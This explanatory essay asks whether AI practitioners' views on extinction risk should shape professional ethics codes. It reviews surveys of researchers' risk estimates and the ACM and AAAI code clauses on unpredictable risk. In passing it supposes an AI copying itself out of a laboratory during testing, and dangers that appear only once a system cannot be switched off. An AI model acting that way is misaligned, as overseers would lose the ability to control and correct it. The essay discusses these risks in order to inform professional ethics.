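# Whether AI practitioners' views on long-run AI risk should shape professional ethics codes

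## Professional codes, oaths and licences, and the question they raise for AI

A professional code is a written set of duties that a profession, or a society within it, adopts for its members. England had no formal code of engineering ethics before the mid-1800s, and the United States had none before 1900, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Engineering and ethics* (1998). Codes for AI are much newer. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) adopted one in 2019 for AI practitioners, the people who research, build, test or deploy AI systems as paid or published work. They disagree about long-run AI risk, meaning the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. Should that disagreement affect the ethical rules they share?

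A professional society may ask two engineers on the same team to sign the same code of ethics, even though one expects advanced AI to cure diseases and the other thinks there is a 20% chance it will end humanity.

Both engineers are plausible. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma told Gosier (2026), in an interview published as *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, that some builders expect AI to make people better at curing each other. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

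Suppose the code requires members to report failed safety tests. Both the hopeful engineer and the worried engineer can readily sign that. If the code also requires members to avoid causing serious harm, the hopeful engineer can sign and keep working, but the worried engineer has to wonder whether continuing to work would break the code.

### Codes, oaths, licences and laws

Four instruments can put duties on someone like these engineers, and people often run them together.

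| | Who writes it | Who enforces it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional code | A profession or its society | The society, colleagues, the member's own conscience | Members, and arguably anyone who claims to belong to the profession |
| Oath | Whoever drafts the words, such as a school or a few researchers | Mostly the swearer's conscience and reputation | Only the people who swear it |
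| Licence | A government | A board that the government appoints | Everyone who wants to practise |
| Law | Legislatures and regulators | Courts and regulators | Everyone in the jurisdiction, willing or not |

The philosopher Michael Davis argues that fairness obliges professionals to follow their profession's code (Davis, in the encyclopedia entry *Codes of Ethics*). Engineers who keep their code earn special trust from the public. Anyone who says "I am an engineer" benefits from that trust, and so owes it to other engineers to keep the code too. This duty applies even to engineers who never promised to keep the code, because the profession treats the claim to be an engineer as the commitment. Law and medicine go further and require a formal commitment to the code as a condition of entry.

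An oath is a promise that an individual makes, usually in public, to keep certain duties, whereas a code can exist without anyone swearing to it. One current example is the Oxford Oath for AI Practitioners, a voluntary commitment to put the common good ahead of technical efficiency. El País' *El reverendo que quiere poner límites a la IA* (2026) describes it as a kind of Hippocratic oath for the field. However, *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026) suggests that physicians swear their oath because they are already ethical, not that the oath makes them ethical.

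A licence is legal permission to practise, which the authorities can refuse or withdraw. A certification usually comes from a private body, and nobody legally needs one to work (Torpey, 2016, *Will I need a license or certification for my job?*). In 2015, nearly three-quarters of American healthcare practitioners and technical staff held a licence, while nearly 9% of workers in computing and mathematics held a certification but no licence.

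Some codes also have legal force, such as Chile's code for engineers and the Nuremberg Code on human experimentation, which has become part of international law. A code's name does not reliably show what kind of code it is. Chiodo separates a "code of ethics", which covers a profession's duties to the public, from a narrower "code of conduct" about personal behaviour such as honesty and competence. Davis thinks that distinction is hard to defend in theory, since both kinds set special standards and both are binding. Microsoft's 2026 "code of conduct" for AI governs the company's models, not the people who build them.

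### What a code can do

Frankel (1989), in *Professional codes*, divides codes into aspirational, educational and regulatory ones and discusses eight functions. For the two engineers, five matter most.

- A code guides members where common sense runs out. Davis ranks this use above all the others. The same text teaches newcomers and reminds old hands of what they might forget.
- It coordinates. An engineer who holds back a release for another week of tests pays for it alone if rivals don't wait. If everyone in the field has to run those tests, caution costs the engineer no ground. Davis (2007), in *Eighteen rules for writing a code of professional ethics*, builds this into the ideal of a code: standards that each member, thinking at their best, wants all the others to follow, even at the price of following them too.
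- It informs the public about what they can fairly expect from someone in the profession.
- It backs a member who refuses an order. Sharma's hope for an AI profession is that an engineer could turn down an instruction as contrary to professional standards without having to resign.
- It grounds discipline. AAAI can suspend or expel a member who violates its code.

Discipline fits poorly with a code's other uses. Davis warns that it makes a code more like just another law. People who expect formal proceedings may also oppose clauses they would have accepted as guidance. Both engineers might accept a sentence about catastrophic risk as advice, for example, but one might object if a committee could punish people for violating it.

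Any code needs a shared baseline of duties that every practitioner must keep, whatever they believe about AI's future. Reporting a failed test is plausibly one of these duties, but it is harder to say how far the baseline extends. Davis, who helped write the software engineering code that two large computing societies adopted in the late 1990s, found that the drafters could agree on what to require of software engineers but not on what to recommend beyond that.

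### Why AI is an awkward case

AI practitioners don't need a licence to work, so one whom AAAI expels can keep working, whereas a doctor who loses a licence has to stop practising medicine.

The closest American precedent for licensing AI practitioners, the licensing of software engineers, did not go well. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and a dedicated exam followed in 2013, according to NSPE (2018), the national society for licensed engineers. The exam council NCEES counted 81 candidates over five sittings and decided in 2018 to drop the exam after a final round in April 2019. One obstacle was a general engineering exam that candidates had to pass first. IEEE-USA noted that many competent software engineers had backgrounds that did not prepare them for it.

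That points to a second difficulty, the number of routes into the work. D’Agostino (2022), in *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*, observes that medical practitioners are a more homogeneous group than AI researchers, who may come from computer science but also from agriculture, finance, biology or the military. It is hard to license an occupation that nobody can draw a line around. Nebraska, whose criteria the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) quotes, considers a licence most appropriate when four conditions hold:

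- the work could do the public enough harm to justify restricting entry;
- practitioners are highly independent and nobody can supervise them closely;
- a short, clear definition can separate the work from that of other regulated professions;
- the work does not consist mainly of things that ordinary people do anyway.

AI plausibly meets the harm condition, even if the hopeful engineer is right about the long run, since deployed systems already make consequential mistakes. The definition condition is harder to meet because it is unclear who belongs to the profession. A researcher who trains a large model is practising AI. A hospital analyst who adapts that model to sort X-rays probably is too, but may never have thought of it as joining a profession. The independence condition is also doubtful. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025), which proposed licensing AI engineers, describes them as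 acting at the behest of companies, which suggests they have less independence than a physician alone with a patient.

AI also has no single professional society. AAAI, the Association for Computing Machinery and BCS, the British professional body for computing, all have some claim to speak for part of the field, and practitioners need not join any of them. AAAI addresses its code to all AI professionals, including students, influencers and anyone who uses AI "in an impactful way", but it can discipline only its own members. Chiodo asks to whom mathematicians, who also have no accrediting body, would swear an oath, and the same question applies to AI practitioners. Davis's fairness argument is also somewhat weaker here, because it relies on the trust that comes with a professional title, and it is not obvious that "AI engineer" carries much trust yet.

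An AI code is still possible, but it would have to rely heavily on conscience and peer pressure. Davis points out that university teachers, journalists and financial analysts have professions without licences, and advises drafters to keep the code separate from licensing. Many current proposals for controlling AI avoid relying on individual conscience by addressing companies instead. The standards body that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 would test models before release, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. It would not settle what obligations an engineer has after deciding that a model should not exist.

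### What practitioners disagree about

The two engineers seem to have one disagreement. They could easily have four, and a code would have to treat them differently.

They may disagree about facts and probabilities, such as how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI and how bad that would be. More evidence can in principle narrow this gap, but so far there is plenty of room for confident people on both sides. In BCS's *To prevent ‘AI’s Post Office’, experts should be licensed*, Rashik Parmar, then BCS's chief executive, said that many people are "wrongly convinced" that AI will turn out like *The Terminator*. The worried engineer would reject that prediction, which came from the head of a body that writes a professional code.

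People who agree about the eventual danger can still disagree about when it will come. Hassabis thinks artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, is probably only a few years away. In 2025 Sharma described "rogue AI" as a long-term possibility, but a year later told Gosier that it had arrived sooner than expected. Timing matters because professional codes take a long time to develop. The software engineering code took almost six years from its official start to its first adoption. At that pace, a code begun in December 2026 would be adopted late in 2032, which is soon enough if the danger is forty years away but too late if it is four.

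Even if new evidence brought both engineers to the same 20%, they could still disagree about values, which no experiment can settle. One might accept the gamble for the sake of people dying now of diseases that AI could cure, while the other might think that nobody may take such a gamble on behalf of billions of people who never agreed to it. The companies are similarly split over what people might owe to AI systems. According to Forbes BiH's *Microsoft piše kodeks ponašanja kako bi AI ostao pod ljudskom kontrolom*, Microsoft holds that its AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models could have rights, while Anthropic calls it deeply uncertain whether its model Claude could have consciousness or moral status. That dispute is partly about facts, but what people would owe to a conscious AI is a question of values.

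Finally, practitioners disagree about which risks deserve attention first. Dent (2018), in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, called the impulse to teach machines human values admirable, but argued that the effect of already deployed systems on people's lives was also important, and more immediate. A person can hold that view without having any estimate of the risk of extinction. In its case for registering AI professionals, BCS cited the Post Office scandal, in which British sub-postmasters faced prosecution based on faulty computer evidence. Someone who starts from that case will want clauses about testing, disclosure and whistleblowing. An engineer worried about extinction may want those clauses too, but still think they miss the main danger.

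### The possible answers

One answer is that beliefs about long-run risk are irrelevant to the code. Two surgeons can disagree about the afterlife and still follow the same rules about sterile instruments. On this view, a professional society specifies what members must do and leaves them to form their own expectations about the future. This works only if drafters can state the important duties without taking a position on catastrophe. They can easily do so for a duty to report a failed test, but it is less clear that they can for a duty to avoid serious harm, as the worried engineer found.

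The opposite answer is that these beliefs should set the code's content. If many of the people who know the technology best report a real chance of disaster, their code should respond, perhaps by forbidding certain work until someone has shown that it is safe. Anyone who holds this view has to decide whether to follow the beliefs of a majority or, if the stakes are high enough, those of a worried minority. They also have to turn a wide range of probability estimates into a single rule.

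A code could instead take no position on the probability and add duties about handling uncertainty. Members might have to disclose evidence that bears on the risk, say how confident they are and why, or reassess a system as it changes. These duties don't require members to agree on a number, but they do assume that the risk is uncertain enough to justify the effort. An engineer who puts the risk at practically zero may therefore see them as a milder form of the worried side's position.

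The remaining answer leaves the matter to individual conscience, so the worried engineer decides whether to stay, refuse some tasks or quit. Dent comes close to this answer in asking each researcher to reflect on their own responsibilities. The code takes no view on catastrophe, just as it would if the professional society considered the belief irrelevant. But a society that leaves the matter to conscience might add a conscience clause, which lets a professional refuse certain work on moral grounds without penalty. It would have no obvious reason to add one if it considered the belief irrelevant.

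A profession could also answer this question differently for oaths and licences. An oath binds only the people who choose to swear it, so its drafters can include a view about catastrophe without forcing it on engineers who are more hopeful. If a licence required the same view, hopeful engineers who refused to affirm it would lose their jobs.

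## What AI practitioners believe about long-run risk

Most claims about what AI practitioners believe come from one series of surveys. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey four times since 2016, each time inviting people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The newest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, though the answers date from December 2024.

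### How likely researchers think catastrophe is

Survey respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median estimate was 5% in 2023. In 2024 it was 10%, with a mean of 18.3%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts put three versions of the question to different researchers. Of the 1,489 people who answered one version, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The worried engineer's 20% is twice the 2024 median and close to the mean.

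The doubling of the median probably overstates the change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% while opinion shifts, then jump to 10%. The mean rose by only about two points, from 16.2%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents, depending on how the question was worded, already gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

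Researchers disagree more widely than either average suggests. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared the researchers' 2023 answers with those of 241 AI models. The middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models and from 0% to 70% for the researchers. A professional society that wrote "10%" into its code would be adopting the midpoint of a field whose members' views range from seeing no risk to thinking catastrophe more likely than not.

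Many individuals also have mixed expectations. Grace and colleagues asked the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey about the effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, so about a third of all respondents were both hopeful and worried. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. Optimists and pessimists may therefore hold more similar beliefs than their conclusions suggest. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that respondents on average put a 52% probability on good outcomes of some kind, 27% on bad ones and the rest on roughly neutral ones.

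A much smaller October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news outlet Cybernews also found more optimists than pessimists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, 19.4% expected it to be somewhat negative, and 9.7% extremely negative. The 9.7% is the share of respondents who expected an extremely negative outcome, whereas AI Impacts' 10% is the probability that the median respondent gave to such an outcome.

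### Why so few name extinction as their main worry

Researchers at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Portfolio reports that when asked an open question about their concerns, only 3% of respondents named existential risk, roughly the risk of extinction or something equally final, as their main one.

In one survey, half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, while in the other, hardly any called it their main worry. The surveys had different samples, but the same people could give both answers without contradicting themselves. For example, a researcher might give a 10% chance to extinction at some point and be practically certain that fake videos will mislead voters at the next election. She would write 10% if asked for the probability of extinction, but may well write "misinformation" if asked what worries her most, because it is already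 happening or because she has some idea what to do about it.

AI Impacts' own respondents show this pattern. In the 2024 survey, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals. That is still far more than the 3% in the UCL survey, but AI Impacts' respondents could mark as many scenarios as they liked, while the UCL survey was meant to identify a main concern.

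Experts differ on which AI risks worry them most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts picked the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of experts picked that area, and 23.5% picked the centralisation of power, which came second. If the experts had chosen at random, each area would have been picked by about 12.5% of them. The experts' concerns also differed from ratings of severity, with overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranking eighth for concern but twentieth when specialists rated how bad each risk would be.

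The same group put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years at 10% if nobody adds safeguards, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. That figure matches AI Impacts' median only by coincidence. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

The UCL result does not show that researchers consider extinction negligible, nor does the AI Impacts result show that they worry about it a great deal. Someone drafting a code might reasonably conclude from the UCL result that preventing extinction should not displace every other duty, and from the AI Impacts result that there should be a reason for leaving it out.

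### How much depends on who answers

AI Impacts and UCL both tried to reach AI researchers in general. Surveys of people who already work on catastrophic risk produce much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers from the existential-risk and AI safety communities gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They were attending a summit on the subject and had agreed to share their answers publicly.

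*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports even higher estimates from an audience at Harvard, surveyed before an event on the topic. Their median answer fell in the band from 40% to 60%, about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a very similar question in 2023. Some of the gap may come from the change in wording, from having people choose a band instead of writing in a number, or from two more years of AI progress. But the audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI and extinction, and most people who consider the subject silly presumably stayed away.

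The Harvard audience was not a sample of practitioners, but most of the safety leaders are practitioners, and so is a conference author who has never thought about extinction. A professional society that consulted only its safety specialists would therefore get an estimate of the risk more than twice as high as one that surveyed every member. Either approach is defensible, because specialists have studied the arguments for longer, but many of them chose the field because the arguments had already convinced them.

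### Disputes about the surveys

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the 2024 survey and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The response rate in 2023 was 15%. Critics worry that people who fear AI are more likely to reply. In the extreme case where everyone who ignored the 2024 invitation would have put the risk below 10%, the share putting it at 10% or more would fall from 51% to about 5%.

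Grace gives several reasons in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to think that concern about AI risk had little effect on who answered the survey. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered one question finished the survey, so few unconcerned researchers can have quit when extinction came up. The most persuasive evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was also 5%, so committed worriers can't have produced the headline figure.

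The drawback of that check is that many of the estimates came from people who had barely considered the question. In the forum discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one participant doubted that such a broad group could all be experts. Another replied that the survey was aimed at people who publish in machine learning, without implying that they had any special knowledge of risk. This is a fair defence of the survey, but it doesn't justify headlines that present the result as an expert assessment of extinction risk.

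AI Impacts' checks also concern the 2023 survey, so they can't rule out that the lower response rate in 2024 changed who answered. But UCL's survey had a response rate of only 4%, so anyone who dismisses the 10% because of response rates should dismiss the 3% too. The UCL team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires, and Grace, who is defending a rival survey, considers UCL's methods weaker in most respects.

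Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the way AI Impacts framed its question about extinction. Wording does affect the answers, but its effect on the median is modest. Every version of the extinction question in 2023 produced a median of either 5% or 10%. The mean varied more. Respondents who divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, gave the worst one 9% on average, while the mean was 16.2% when the question covered only extinction or disempowerment. The two questions aren't identical, but people plausibly give a disaster a smaller share when they have to weigh it against four alternatives.

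Respondents may also not have thought their probabilities through. One question asked how soon AI would become vastly better than humans at all professions once high-level machine intelligence exists, and the median respondent gave a 10% chance that this would happen within two years. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this answer senseless because such machines, by definition, already do everything better than human workers.

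Some respondents who are unused to probabilities probably wrote "5%" when they meant "almost certainly not". That explanation is much less plausible for the quarter of respondents who wrote 25% or more.

**The sponsor's interests.** Scientific American also connected the survey to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Critics of the movement say this focus distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Grace replies that funding for this work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money also went to paying respondents, so that people with no interest in the subject would answer. Grace argues that it would make little sense to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then add bias to please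 the funder.

This answers the charge of deliberate distortion fairly well, but not the milder worry that researchers ask about what concerns them. A team that fears extinction asks for its probability, while a team that suspects the public debate is exaggerated asks an open-ended question. Neither is cheating, but each team's choice of question did much to determine what it could find.

According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks its sample includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its addresses. This is a serious gap for anyone writing an ethics code, since a clause about the most capable models would apply mainly to these people. It is hard to tell which way the gap biases the results. Company staff see unreleased systems, which might make them more worried or more confident, and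 their salaries and shares depend on the work continuing. Interviews with a dozen current and former laboratory employees in 2026 can't fill the gap. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the organisers found people through their own contacts and that safety teams were overrepresented.

Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect where AI will lead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that nobody has a track record of predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), so there is no good way to tell whose probabilities to trust. Kauk notes that specialists' estimates of existential risk differ by roughly a factor of ten from those of superforecasters,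 people with unusually good records on other questions. Those records are a reason to take superforecasters seriously, but they come from questions that had answers within a few months or years. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton considers a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also says that nobody knows how to estimate it.

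Grace replies that people often assumed nobody who works on AI was worried, and the survey shows this to be false. Grace also argues that every policy relies on a guess about the future, so the rough guesses of many informed people are better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

Only the second reply requires the guesses to be reasonably accurate. The first is a claim about what researchers believe, which a survey can establish even if every respondent forecasts badly. A code that merely acknowledged serious disagreement among its members could rely on the first reply alone, but a code that banned a line of research because the risk is 10% would need that number to be roughly right.

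### What the surveys reveal about the four disagreements

The surveys show wide disagreement about the size of the risk but reveal less about the reasons for it. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts suggests one reason. Its respondents fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they may be unable to control. People with such different views of the technology would likely give different probabilities. Even so, 78% of the experts agreed or strongly agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

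Some sceptics reject the attempt to estimate the risk at all. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that predictions of doom are not. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, objects more specifically to the scenario in which AI creates a virus that kills everyone. Xing argues that a biological design needs the right sequence, temperature and order of assembly, and that a single misplaced piece ruins it. More evidence could change the minds of Xing or Xing's opponents. Khlaaf's position is harder to record in a survey, because a person who thinks that no number is justified still has to enter one or skip the question.

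Researchers' views have changed most on timing, where their answers also depend most on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when they will be able to do every occupation. The table shows the year by which respondents, taken together, gave each a 50% chance of happening. The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues and the last from Portfolio.

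| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecasts in the two columns are at least 56 years apart in every survey, although they should be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. A drafter checking whether there is time for a six-year code process would get a very different impression from each column. In both columns, however, researchers expect these machines sooner than they did in 2022.

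These answers are also two years old. In the Cybernews survey of October 2026, 22.3% of researchers said AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. However, Cybernews used a less demanding definition of AGI, roughly the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that people who fear an AI takeover used to place the worst danger perhaps a decade away and now place it in the next few years. Most of them still don't expect it within months, and many premises of their arguments remain contested.

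Practitioners' forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive can be mistaken for views on whether it would be dangerous. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then the head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of AAAI when they expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, 92.5% said it was more than 25 years away or would never come. Etzioni concluded in MIT Technology Review that the experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that he had asked about timing, not danger.

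AI Impacts' first survey asked both when high-level machine intelligence would arrive and how dangerous it might be. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents put its arrival 45 years away, yet their median probability for an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction was 5%. Many of them evidently thought the technology could be both distant and dangerous.

The surveys contain very little about values. The closest question asked was which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Support for a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9% in a year. Opinion may have shifted further since. Nearly 40% of Cybernews' respondents wanted to slow the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026) apparently describes the same survey in *AI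 researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, and reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping them.

But a preference about speed depends on both values and predictions. A researcher who wants faster progress may think the risk is tiny, or may think it is 20% and worth taking for the sake of people who are dying now. Those two researchers would give the same answer to a question about pace, but they would probably react very differently to a clause about risking other people's lives. Telling them apart would require asking researchers what chance of extinction they would accept in return for which benefits.

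The best-known document on priorities is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in 2023. It ranks reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. The statement gives no probability or date, so people who disagreed about both could sign it. But because it ranks priorities, someone who thought discrimination by existing systems should come first could refuse to sign without disputing anyone's estimate of the risk.

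Researchers agree much more about the need for safety research than about the risk of extinction. In 2016, 47% of those surveyed wanted the field to give AI safety more priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found 68% in a later survey, and AI Impacts' 2024 survey found 72%. The samples differ, so the trend is only approximate. The question behind the 68% figure also defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Respondents could support that work without taking extinction risk seriously.

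## What existing AI codes and oaths say about long-run risk

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted its current code of ethics in June 2018. The code does not contain the words "extinction", "catastrophe" or "superintelligence", but it includes a rule for systems whose dangers nobody can predict (ACM, 2018). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) later copied that rule into its code for AI professionals. The rule is the closest either society comes to addressing the worried engineer's problem.

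### The ACM clause on unpredictable risk

Clause 2.5 of the ACM Code of Ethics requires members to evaluate computer systems thoroughly, including their possible risks. Members should take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members need to reassess them frequently "as the system evolves in use", or the system "should not be deployed". They must also tell "appropriate parties" about anything that might lead to major risk.

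The clause applies whenever people can't predict the risks, whatever size they guess them to be. An engineer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and one who puts it at 20% can both admit that they might be badly wrong, and that is enough for the clause to apply. Researchers' estimates vary so widely that the possibility of error is hard to deny. Someone certain that the risk is zero could still argue that a system's future risks are perfectly predictable, and the clause doesn't make anyone responsible for settling that dispute.

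Taken literally, the clause is also easy to satisfy. It sets no level of risk at which deployment has to stop, so a company that reassesses a model every month could keep it deployed whatever the reassessments find. Clause 2.9, on security, goes slightly further by suggesting that the best option may be not to build a system when misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, but the harm that worries the engineer may never happen.

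The wording changed several times in the eighteen months before adoption. *Making a Positive Impact*, in Communications of the ACM, shows that clause 2.5 of the first draft, from December 2016, did not mention unpredictable risks. The second draft added the rule on these risks, which called for extraordinary care over "self-changing systems" and for reassessment "as the system develops". ACM's comparison of the second and third drafts (2017) shows that "as the system develops" became "as the system evolves in use". The final version replaced "self-changing" with "machine learning".

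Both changes matter for long-run risk. A system can be dangerous before anyone releases it, for instance if it copies itself out of a laboratory during testing. The second draft plausibly covered that stage, whereas the final wording ties reassessment to use. Checks during use work best when harm grows slowly enough for someone to notice it and switch the system off. They help much less if the danger becomes clear only once nobody can switch the system off.

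"Self-changing" also suggests an AI that rewrites itself, which is one way people expect superintelligence to arise. "Machine learning" covers any system that learned from data, including spam filters and models that stay fixed after training. The final clause therefore covers many more systems but refers less directly to the kind that worries people most.

ACM's drafters at first resisted naming any technology. When members asked for principles on AI, the drafters replied in Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, that such principles were beyond the scope of a general code. They added that people working in AI could already derive from clause 2.5 a duty to analyse the future effects of "self-mutating code". They preferred to put advice about particular technologies in supporting materials, which are much easier to change. Other members then complained that the code did not address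 systems that learn. According to *ACM Code of Ethics* in Communications of the ACM, the drafters agreed but wanted wording that would also fit future technologies, though they named machine learning a few months later.

That reversal is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a clause on catastrophe, but the drafters had also decided that the code should express the profession's consensus on ethical issues. A sentence about extinction would have failed that test in 2018 and would probably fail it today. The lack of such a sentence in the ACM code is therefore weak evidence that its drafters considered the risk negligible, since they might have left it out even if several of them were worried.

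ACM's ethics committee can recommend updates, but the 2018 text appears to be the latest. The one before it dated from 1992.

### What the rest of the ACM code offers the worried engineer

Clause 1.2 of the ACM code, "Avoid harm", does not settle whether an engineer worried about long-run AI risk may keep working. It defines harm as negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones, and its examples include injury, lost data and damage to the environment. The second draft also listed unjustified death. The final version omits that example but describes its list as incomplete.

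More seriously, the clause has no rule about how large a chance of harm a member may take. It requires the people responsible for unintended harm to undo or mitigate it as much as possible. That is sensible for a data breach, but it can't work for human extinction because nobody would be left to carry it out.

Some members had asked for clear definitions of "harm" and "public good". The drafters declined, partly because social values change and partly because they expect professionals to keep thinking about what such words mean. ACM therefore deliberately left the engineer's question to its members' judgement.

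The drafters dealt more directly with a disagreement about military and police work. Some commenters thought the clause on harm was inconsistent with this work, where people build some systems partly to cause harm. The drafters added that when harm is an intentional part of a system, those responsible must ensure that it is ethically justified. A footnote explains that this was to make clear that the code does not prohibit working in the defence industry, so both pacifists and missile engineers can belong to ACM.

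ACM's code requires people to justify harm only if they intend it, and almost nobody who builds advanced AI intends to end humanity. The code could also require anyone who knowingly accepts a chance of catastrophe to justify taking it, but it doesn't.

Clause 2.6 of the code makes a professional's own ethical judgement "the final guide" in deciding whether to accept an assignment. Under the stricter first draft, a member who found reasons against a project had to disclose them and was not supposed to accept the work unless the project changed, with an exception for people whom a contract or the law obliged to continue. Under the final version, a worried engineer may refuse but doesn't have to. The code also doesn't protect members whose employers fire them for refusing, as a full conscience clause would.

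The reporting duties suit new evidence better than old beliefs. The drafters generally preferred "should" to "must", because a member who faces two conflicting "musts" breaks the code whatever they do. In their third draft, which used "should" 76 times and "must" three times, members "should" report major risks. The final version changed this to "must". An engineer who sees a model fail a safety test therefore has a firm duty to tell someone. It is much less clear what an engineer should report if the model has passed every test but they still think the whole project has a 20% chance of ending in disaster. Their manager may have heard this view many times. Clause 1.2 also warns that "capricious or misguided" reporting can itself do harm, and a sceptical manager might apply those words to this kind of report.

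Clause 2.7, on informing the public, could bring the two engineers into conflict. The first draft included an obligation to counter "any false views related to computing", which the hopeful engineer might apply to talk of extinction and the worried engineer to reassurance. Under the gentler final version, members should "respectfully address" inaccurate or misleading information. Both engineers could follow it by publicly correcting each other, which is probably healthier than one accusing the other of breaking the code.

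Clause 3.7 of the code also requires professionals to ensure that someone develops a standard of care when a system becomes part of society's infrastructure and no appropriate standard exists. The first draft said only that there "may be" such a duty. The clause could support work on standards for catastrophic risk, but it applies when society comes to depend on a system, however safe or dangerous the system is. It would plausibly cover a widely used chatbot but might not cover a more capable model that a company keeps in its laboratory.

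### How AAAI, IEEE and NeurIPS treat the same risk

AAAI adopted its code in January 2019, seven months after ACM adopted its own. Its clause 2.5, on unpredictable risk, is the same as ACM's except that it says "AI professionals" instead of "computing professionals". AAAI was evidently willing to rewrite other clauses. Its privacy clause, for example, requires members to use personal information in accordance with the law, whereas ACM's requires legitimate ends and respect for people's rights.

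The clause on "extraordinary care" for machine learning, which AAAI borrowed from ACM's code, fits AI professionals a little awkwardly. ACM's members include people who build payroll software, so the clause covers a minority of their systems. For many AAAI members, machine learning is nearly all they do. Requiring extraordinary care in everything either raises the standard for the whole field or stops meaning much, and the code gives no examples to show which AAAI intended.

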